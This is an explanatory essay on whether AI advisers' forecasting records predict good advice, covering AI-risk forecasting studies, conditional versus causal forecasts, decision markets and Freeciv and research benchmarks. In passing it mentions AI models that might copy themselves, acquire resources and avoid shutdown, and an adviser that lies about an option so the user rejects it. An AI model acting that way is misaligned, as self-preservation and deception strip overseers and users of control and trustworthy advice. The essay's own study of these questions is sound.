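A short-run question can help a user choose between two advisers only if they give different answers. If one adviser gives the correct probability, *p*, and the other gives *q*, the average evidence from each question equals the first adviser's expected lead on the log score, D(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). Reaching odds of ten to one in favour of the better adviser takes about 2,700 independent questions on average if the advisers say 62% and 60%, but about 26 if they say 50% and 30%.

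An AI adviser can answer thousands of candidate questions in a day, so a user can easily find the ones on which two advisers disagree. But the answers also have to be relevant to the long-run question. Two advisers may disagree strongly about next quarter's chip sales even if neither thinks chip sales have much to do with extinction.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for short-run questions that do bear on long-run views. In April and May 2023 they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify what evidence would change their minds. Eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, initially gave a median 0.1% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. The initial median among eleven "concerned" participants was 25%.

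The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants held video calls in pairs and helped produce about 250 ideas for questions, most of which would resolve by 2030. The organisers then collected forecasts on the most promising ones. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The organisers used those two figures and each participant's overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe to calculate the chance if the answer was "no".

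These numbers give the question's value of information, which is how much a person can expect to learn from the answer. Let *u* be the person's current probability of catastrophe, *c* the chance of a "yes", and *u*₁ and *u*₀ the probability of catastrophe after a "yes" and a "no". The value is

*c* × D(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*u*₀, *u*).

The best question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. Yael (a pseudonym), a concerned participant, gave catastrophe a 22.9% chance and this finding a 31.5% chance. Yael's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 30.5% after a "yes" and fall to 19.4% after a "no". The question's value to Yael is 0.315 × 0.0153 + 0.685 × 0.0036, or about 0.0073. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.538,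 so the question is worth about 1.4% as much.

A second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much closer the answer is expected to bring two people's forecasts. Blake, a skeptic, gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance and would hardly change that forecast whatever the answer. Blake and Yael start 22.7 percentage points apart, and would be 30.3 points apart after a "yes" and 19.2 after a "no". Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's forecasts into a 22.2% chance of a "yes", which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points. (They report 21.5, but their figures give 21.7.) So this question, one of the best that 22 people could find in eight weeks, is expected to narrow the gap by only about one point.

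### Why the best questions were still weak

Several popular topics had no value for the median person in either group, including whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require developers to test AI systems before deployment.

Answers to questions about AI's abilities also helped little in judging long-run forecasts. The median concerned participant gave a 10% chance that AI would solve novel maths problems by 2030, and the median skeptic gave 20%. If AI's mathematical results in 2026 meet the study's definition, the skeptics were more accurate. But the answer had no informational value for the median skeptic, and only 0.29% of the maximum for the median concerned participant. A user who took the skeptics' accuracy on the maths question as support for their 0.1% forecast would be relying on a connection that the skeptics didn't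 make.

For the concerned group, the most informative question by far was whether AI would cause explosive economic growth. It provided about 9% of the maximum, but it doesn't resolve until 2070.

Questions were more useful when chosen separately for each participant. The most useful question provided 9.5% of the maximum for the median skeptic and 5.3% for the median concerned participant. These figures are probably too high, because participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions, and picking each person's best result from more than 30 rough forecasts favours results that are too high by chance.

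The questions were weak partly because someone who gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe can't expect to change their mind much. If they thought there was more than a 10% chance that new evidence would raise their estimate to 1%, their estimate should already be above 0.1%. Another reason is that the groups disagreed mainly about later decades. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected it in 2450. Both dates are compatible with almost anything that happens before 2030.

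By the end of the project, the skeptics' median had risen to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave the public and political response to AI as the reason. The remaining gap is hard to attribute to misunderstanding, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

### Testing one step of the argument at a time

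A short-run question may be more useful if it tests one step of a long-run argument instead of the conclusion. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, which METR published in August 2025. One question was whether the rate of AI progress would triple before 2029. METR measured progress by "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. A "yes" required two years with as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024.

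The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. The survey then asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, narrowing the gap from 12 points to 2.5. Both groups would have learned much less from high scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many already expected AI to master it by 2027.

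This result is promising because a test of month-long research projects could be ready within a few years. But the sample was tiny, and the superforecasters accounted for nearly all of the change. The experts' median barely changed, which is odd if they think AI's research ability is what would speed up progress.

The groups also disagreed about whether faster progress would have extreme effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The median expert gave each of four such events more than an 18% chance, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups supposed that progress became three or ten times as fast. The experts generally took this speed-up to mean that AI had matched people's general capabilities, while many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst effects. An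 adviser could therefore predict the pace of AI research perfectly and still be badly wrong about its consequences.

Conditional trees extend this approach to a whole argument. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simplified networks of questions, in which the answer to one changes the probabilities of others. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled general forecasters. The final question was whether AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100, and the study identified four earlier events as the most informative signs. The Forecasting Research Institute says the method produced more informative questions than existing forecasting platforms had. But informative questions can still be slow to resolve, and two of the four signs have deadlines in 2050.

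*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests filling in another person's tree with one's own probabilities. Two AI advisers could do this with each other's trees in minutes. If they agree on every step except whether governments would respond in time, a user can look for questions about government responses and ignore the advisers' records on benchmarks.

A tree also makes an adviser say in advance what each result would mean. Suppose the adviser gives a 5% chance of catastrophe and says that a certain test result would raise this to 15%. If the result arrives and the adviser stays at 5% without a good explanation, the user has found a fault in its reasoning decades before 2100. The check can't show that the 5% was right, though, and an adviser that never expects to change its mind can pass it every time. Claire, one of the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration, gave catastrophe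 a 0.0000001% chance and would have kept to that figure even if leading safety researchers had halved their own estimates.

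## Does forecasting skill carry over to advice on one-off choices?

Forecasting skill seems to carry over only partly to advice. In tests on a strategy game, AI models that forecast well also tended to be better at predicting how much difference an action would make. But when four of them gave advice in a small trial, the best forecaster gave the worst advice. Good advice also depends on finding options, choosing the right moment and weighing values, which ordinary forecasting questions don't test.

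### What a recommendation contains

Suppose a government asks an adviser whether to make outside audits of AI companies mandatory now or wait for voluntary commitments to work. The adviser recommends a law now. Its advice might rest on claims like these:

| Claim | Kind of claim |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than half of the leading AI companies will publish an outside audit within a year | Forecast that resolves within a year |
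| Parliament will pass an audit law by December if the government proposes one this spring | Forecast that resolves within a year, but only if the government proposes the law |
| Companies will stop paying for voluntary audits once one delays a profitable release | Forecast that may take years to resolve |
| An AI system will cause a major disaster before 2035 | Forecast that may take years to resolve |
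| Mandatory audits would find more dangerous faults than voluntary ones | Causal claim |
| A law passed now wouldn't lock in a poor auditing standard | Causal claim |
| Preventing some accidents is worth delaying useful products | Value judgment |

Only the forecasts about published audits and the vote can enter the adviser's track record in time to help. If few companies publish audits, the adviser was right that the voluntary commitments were failing. That doesn't show a law would do better, because companies might meet a legal duty with equally shallow audits.

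Even a perfect forecast may not determine the best choice. Suppose an audit law causes 10 units of harm through paperwork and delays. If the voluntary commitments work, waiting a year causes no harm. If they fail, waiting causes *L* units of extra harm, and the government then passes the law anyway. Waiting has the lower expected harm if the chance that the commitments work is above *L*/(*L* + 10). That threshold is 33% if *L* is 5 and 60% if *L* is 15. An adviser that correctly gives the commitments a 50% chance of working can still recommend the wrong choice if it is wrong about *L*. The value of *L* depends on how many accidents a year of mandatory audits would prevent, which is a causal claim, and on how bad those accidents would be, which is partly a value judgment.

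This calculation assumes that the government can still pass the law next year. If it may lose its majority before then, waiting could mean it never passes the law. An adviser therefore has to judge when the chance to act will disappear as well as what the action would do.

The calculation also considers only two options. A third is for the government to pass a law now that takes effect only if fewer than half of the companies have published an audit by a certain date. A forecasting question already contains its options, so an adviser gets no credit for thinking of a new one. It also gets no credit for noticing that the government has asked the wrong question. For example, whether auditors can examine models before release may matter more than whether the audits are mandatory.

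Astral Codex Ten suggests leaving the value judgments to the user. An AI system would describe what the country might look like under each candidate and discuss which outcome the user prefers, instead of telling them how to vote. This is sensible, but the adviser still has to decide which consequences to describe. A description of audits that covers their costs but omits the accidents they might prevent would favour waiting.

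### Why conditional forecasts mislead

Advisers need causal forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if someone brings about some other event. In the real world, people can usually score only conditional forecasts, which give the probability of the outcome if people observe that event.

Suppose a government sometimes pauses AI development, usually because of warning signs:

| Situation | Chance of a pause | Chance of harm with a pause | Chance of harm without a pause |
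| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning signs (20% of cases) | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| No warning signs (80% of cases) | 10% | 3% | 5% |

A pause always cuts the risk by two fifths. Out of 1,000 such cases, the government pauses in 180 with warning signs and 80 without. Harm follows in about 56 of those 260 cases (22%) and in 46 of the 740 cases without a pause (6%). An adviser that forecasts 22% with a pause and 6% without one is perfectly calibrated, but a minister who read those forecasts as advice would conclude that pausing more than triples the risk.

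The minister needs to know how likely harm would be if the government always paused or never did. The chance would be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 3%, or 8.4%, if it always paused, and 14% if it never did. An adviser that reported these numbers would have a worse expected Brier score, by about 0.018 in cases with a pause and 0.006 in the others, or 0.009 on average. The adviser whose forecasts mislead the minister would therefore have the better track record on such questions.

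Pausing can look harmful even when the link between warning signs and pauses is weaker than this. If warning signs raised the chance of a pause only from 10% to 30%, the conditional forecasts would be 14.6% with a pause and 12.3% without one.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional ones. In the example, the adviser would forecast harm separately for cases with and without warning signs, then weight the results by how common the signs are. Ten yes-or-no background conditions would require forecasts for 1,024 combinations, which is too much work for people but easy for an AI system. Alexander says at least one company already does something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works.

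The method fails if the adviser leaves out something that affects both the pause and the harm. Adding more conditions doesn't always help. If the adviser held constant the number of new models released after the decision, it would hide any benefit the pause had from preventing releases. Some of the most important combinations are rare. Warning signs without a pause occur in only 2% of cases here, so the 50% forecast for those cases would almost never be scored.

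### Decision markets and random choices

Economists have studied a version of this problem since Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. People bet on what will happen under each option, the decision-maker picks the option with the best prices, and the market refunds bets on the others. Hanson called governing this way "futarchy". In *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, Anders_H (2015) pointed out that these prices are conditional forecasts and gave an example in which they lead a society to the wrong decision.

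*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 for heads and refunds bets on the other coin. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but traders may learn which way coin B lands before the market closes. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and its buyers will get their money back, so a bet on coin B is worth more than 59 cents.

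Bolton Bailey turned this into a real market and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the close. According to Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traders had priced coin B well above coin A before then, although they knew coin A was more likely to land heads. Hanson accepts that the bias is real but says it arises only when new information comes out between pricing and the decision. To avoid it, he recommends letting people with inside information trade and running the market just before an announced decision. If the decision date is uncertain, he would include "wait" as an option.

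These remedies may be easier to apply with an AI adviser than with a market. A government can show the adviser its confidential evidence minutes before deciding. An adviser that knows about the warning signs will forecast a 30% chance of harm with a pause and 50% without one, which correctly favors pausing.

But a decision can also reveal motives that nobody has told the adviser about. In one of Dynomight's examples, Tesla's stock price might fall after the chair of its board fired Elon Musk, even if the replacement were better, because the firing would suggest that the chair wanted to ruin Musk and might damage the company in other ways. A government that pauses AI when there are no warning signs may be planning other drastic measures. An adviser that takes this into account answers the conditional question correctly, but the minister still needs an answer to the causal one.

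An adviser can also lie about an option to make sure the user rejects it, as in the earlier example of two campaigns for a bill. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, proves that a market can reward honesty in every case only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If the government is certain not to pause, two experts who disagree only about the effects of a pause will expect the same score for the same forecasts, so no scoring rule can get an honest answer about the pause from both.

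If the government sometimes chooses at random, the organiser can divide each score by the probability that the government would choose that option. Suppose the government follows the recommendation 95% of the time and takes the other option 5% of the time. The organiser then multiplies any score for a forecast about the other option by 20, so the adviser can't expect to gain by changing the decision. But one time in 20, the government has to choose an option it thinks is worse. If it does so only one time in 100, the multiplier rises to 100 and a single result can dominate the adviser's record.

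Pauses chosen at random also don't depend on warning signs. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests that it is easier to cancel a planned change at random now and then than to make an unplanned one. But measuring the effect of a pause this way requires many similar decisions. If the chance of harm is 8.4% with a pause and 14% without one, detecting the difference 80% of the time takes about 490 cases of each. A government could phase in audits for hundreds of small AI companies in random order and compare the results, but only a few companies build the most advanced models.

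### How AI systems handle cause and effect

About a year ago, according to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems didn't seem to fully understand conditionals. The researchers expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse at such questions than top superforecasters. The institute is working on a better test.

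For causal questions, the institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations found cities, trade and fight. A researcher can save a game, change one thing, play on from both versions and compare the results. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) tried this with two changes, making one civilization a republic and giving it 500 gold. The AI models responded to the changes and not just to the word "if", but these were only demonstrations, so they can't show how much harder causal questions are.

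*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test on 475 Freeciv worlds. Eleven AI models forecast quantities such as wealth and military strength, then forecast them again after learning of a change, such as a new technology or extra money. It compared each model's revision with the actual difference between the changed game and an unchanged copy.

Most models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance. The best, Claude Opus 5, was right about 65% of the time, assuming that guessing gets half right. The models were much worse at predicting the size of the effects. On a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1 and predicting no effect scores 0, Opus 5 scored −0.08 in the main version of the test and the others scored between −0.25 and −0.65, so all eleven would have done better by predicting no effect. They tended to overreact, and most revised their forecasts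 nearly as much for trivial changes as for real ones. AI models also exaggerated effects in the study of machine-learning experiments.

Li, Yu and colleagues conclude that skill at ordinary forecasting doesn't reliably extend to predicting the effects of actions. GLM-5.3, for instance, was the best at forecasting quantities but among the worst at predicting the direction of effects. Across the eleven models, their figures still show a correlation of about 0.71 between skill at forecasting quantities and skill at predicting the size of effects (95% interval roughly 0.2 to 0.9). The correlation between forecasting quantities and predicting the direction of effects is about 0.5, but only 0.2 if one model that gave many unreadable answers is left out. A user could therefore use forecasting scores to avoid the weakest models, but not to pick the best one for causal questions.

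### Advice in Freeciv

The same researchers also tested advice. The AI model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next played the game, and four models each reviewed its plan at one point in 36 games. The gains below are in game points after 20 turns, compared with letting the player review its own plan. The forecasting score is a percentage of the best achievable result.

| Adviser | Forecasting score | Average gain from advice | 95% interval |
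| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | −0.66 | −2.70 to 1.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 1.28 | −0.47 to 3.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 1.40 | −0.26 to 3.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | 0.19 | −1.38 to 1.69 |

Every adviser's interval includes zero, so the trial can't show that any one adviser helped. Opus 5's advice was better than Kimi K3's by 1.94 points (interval 0.55 to 3.54), but that is one of six possible comparisons between advisers. Four advisers are far too few to show how forecasting and advice are related.

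The advisers' plans were more useful than their forecasts about those plans. Adding the advisers' plans to the options raised the result by 2.36 points (0.80 to 4.19) when the researchers tried out every plan in each game before choosing the best. There was no clear gain when they relied on any one adviser's forecasts to choose. A government can't try out several audit laws from the same starting point and keep the best, so it would depend on the forecasts.

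Li, Yu and colleagues also describe two games, which they picked after seeing the results. In one, the player was about to give up two undefended cities because it thought their loss was certain. Opus 5 pointed out that the cities would certainly fall if attacked, but might not be attacked. The player strengthened its defences and on average kept two more cities. Yet Opus 5 had forecast badly, expecting the original plan to score between 132 and 174 when the actual scores were between 83 and 111.

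In the other game, GPT-5.6 Sol put the chance of losing a city at only 7% but recommended higher taxes and more defences. No city fell, and the extra spending lowered the score by eight points. The advice may still have been good, because protecting against a 7% risk can be worthwhile even if nothing happens, so judging advice by a single result can easily mislead.

### When yes-or-no scores favour the wrong adviser

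In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a case where relying on the usual score can mean picking the wrong adviser. They asked 28 AI models to forecast ranges for quantities in Freeciv, such as a civilization's territory or treasury. More capable models gave better ranges for the near future but worse ones for the most distant turns, with the rank correlation between capability and accuracy falling from 0.67 to −0.42. On yes-or-no questions, the more capable models still did better.

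The problem appeared when growth was accelerating but might suddenly stop. More capable models detected the growth and raised the top of their range to match, so they were further off when it stopped. The researchers found the same pattern in data on measles, house prices and hyperinflation. In one forecast of Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation but followed the trend anyway, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

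Advice on AI often depends on quantities that have grown this way, such as computing power and revenue. A user who chose an adviser by its record on yes-or-no questions might therefore get a worse estimate of how much to prepare for. But forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low so far, so this may not have done harm yet.

### Forecasts and decisions in companies

Forecasting methods that improve accuracy are not widely used in practical decisions, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*. That makes it hard to find evidence that better forecasts lead to better choices. Some of the best evidence comes from Japan, where the government surveys large companies every year on how fast they expect the economy to grow.

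*Firm Performance and Macro Forecast Accuracy* (Tanaka, Bloom and colleagues, 2018) matched 25 years of these forecasts with the accounts of more than 1,000 companies. A company that expected one percentage point more growth than usual increased its investment growth by about 2.5 points. When a company's forecast was one point too high or too low, its profit was about 8% lower. The study compares each company with itself in other years, so the result isn't simply due to well-run companies being better at both forecasting and business.

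This is good evidence that accurate forecasts help with decisions, but weaker evidence about the value of track records. When the researchers added each company's average error over the previous five years, only the latest error clearly mattered. However, comparing each company with itself removes lasting differences in ability, which a track record is supposed to measure, so this result doesn't show that a long record is a poor guide to how well a company will decide.

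Comparisons between companies give more support for relying on track records. *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?* (Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues) found that better-managed companies forecast both their own sales and the economy more accurately, after accounting for size, age and industry. Good forecasts may help these companies make better choices, or good managers may be better at both forecasting and making decisions.

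A company also makes much the same investment decision every year. It already knows to invest more if the economy will grow faster, so a growth forecast provides most of the remaining information it needs. A government that has never required AI audits knows much less about the effects of its options.

### Scoring the choice itself

Another way to test an adviser is to carry out its recommendations and score the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this for AI research. The AI system under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI system, the same in every test, writes the code and runs the experiments. The test has eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one advanced chip.

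Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same result. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 of these experiments. Simply predicting that each experiment would score the same as the previous one gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The models have closed about half of that gap, improving by about 0.05 a year. Models therefore seem to have improved faster at choosing experiments than at predicting their results. But the two scales are hard to compare, and improvement in the models' final scores, ignoring computing time, hasn't accelerated.

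Predicting results may still help a model choose. When the researchers made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result. With this change, it was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

TasteVal tests choices more directly than a forecasting contest does, but its choices are easier to learn from than strategic ones. The system gets the result of each experiment before proposing the next. It is also usually told how its work will be scored, whereas a government that asks about audits has no agreed way to score the advice. Hiding the scoring method on four tasks roughly halved the efficiency of both models tested, though with so few tasks the result is not statistically significant.

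TasteVal also gives the system its problem instead of letting it choose one. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests that choice by comparing more than 90,000 research proposals written by AI systems with what human researchers went on to publish in the same fields. The AI systems did much worse at choosing what the human researchers would pursue. They were better at finding the general directions than at turning them into specific approaches. But this test measures agreement with human researchers, so an AI system with better judgment than theirs could score low.

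### How much should carry over?

Forecasting skill is most likely to carry over to advice when a choice depends mainly on one forecast. For example, a minister who has already decided to propose an audit law unless half of the companies publish an audit this year mainly needs an accurate forecast of how many will. Forecasting and advice also draw on some of the same abilities. In *CivWorldBench*, a combined score for forecasting, working out hidden facts about the game and predicting the effects of changes correlated at 0.73 with results in real forecasting contests. A poor forecasting record is therefore a good reason to distrust an adviser, even on questions that nobody can score.

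The case against carry-over is stronger for the original question of whether to make audits mandatory, because that choice depends on what a law would change. Ordinary scores can reward an adviser for reporting 22% and 6% when the useful numbers are 8.4% and 14%. In Freeciv, AI models also did worst at estimating effects, even though the game has fixed rules and the researchers could measure every effect. People often can't check such estimates for real policies, as with most of the COVID-19 policies that superforecasters assessed in 2020.

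In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock suggested a way to make forecasts more useful for strategy. Planners imagine several futures and identify early events that would suggest which one is coming. Forecasters then estimate the chances of those events. For audits, the futures might include one where voluntary audits become routine, one where they become a formality and one where an accident forces parliament to act. An early sign that audits are becoming a formality might be that no published audit criticises the company that paid for it.

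This helps with finding options and choosing questions, which forecasting scores don't measure. It doesn't solve the causal problem, because signs that audits are becoming a formality don't show that a law would make them stricter. Thinking through different possibilities may not make the forecasts more accurate either. In experiments with companies, *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) found that encouraging such thinking had no effect on accuracy, while using more data and offering larger rewards improved it moderately.

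An AI adviser could write the scenarios and forecast the early signs in minutes. Harford argues that this would lose part of the benefit, because a good scenario exercise makes experts and decision-makers think about the future together. Officials who do this may notice an option the adviser missed, or realise that they disagree about values rather than the forecast.
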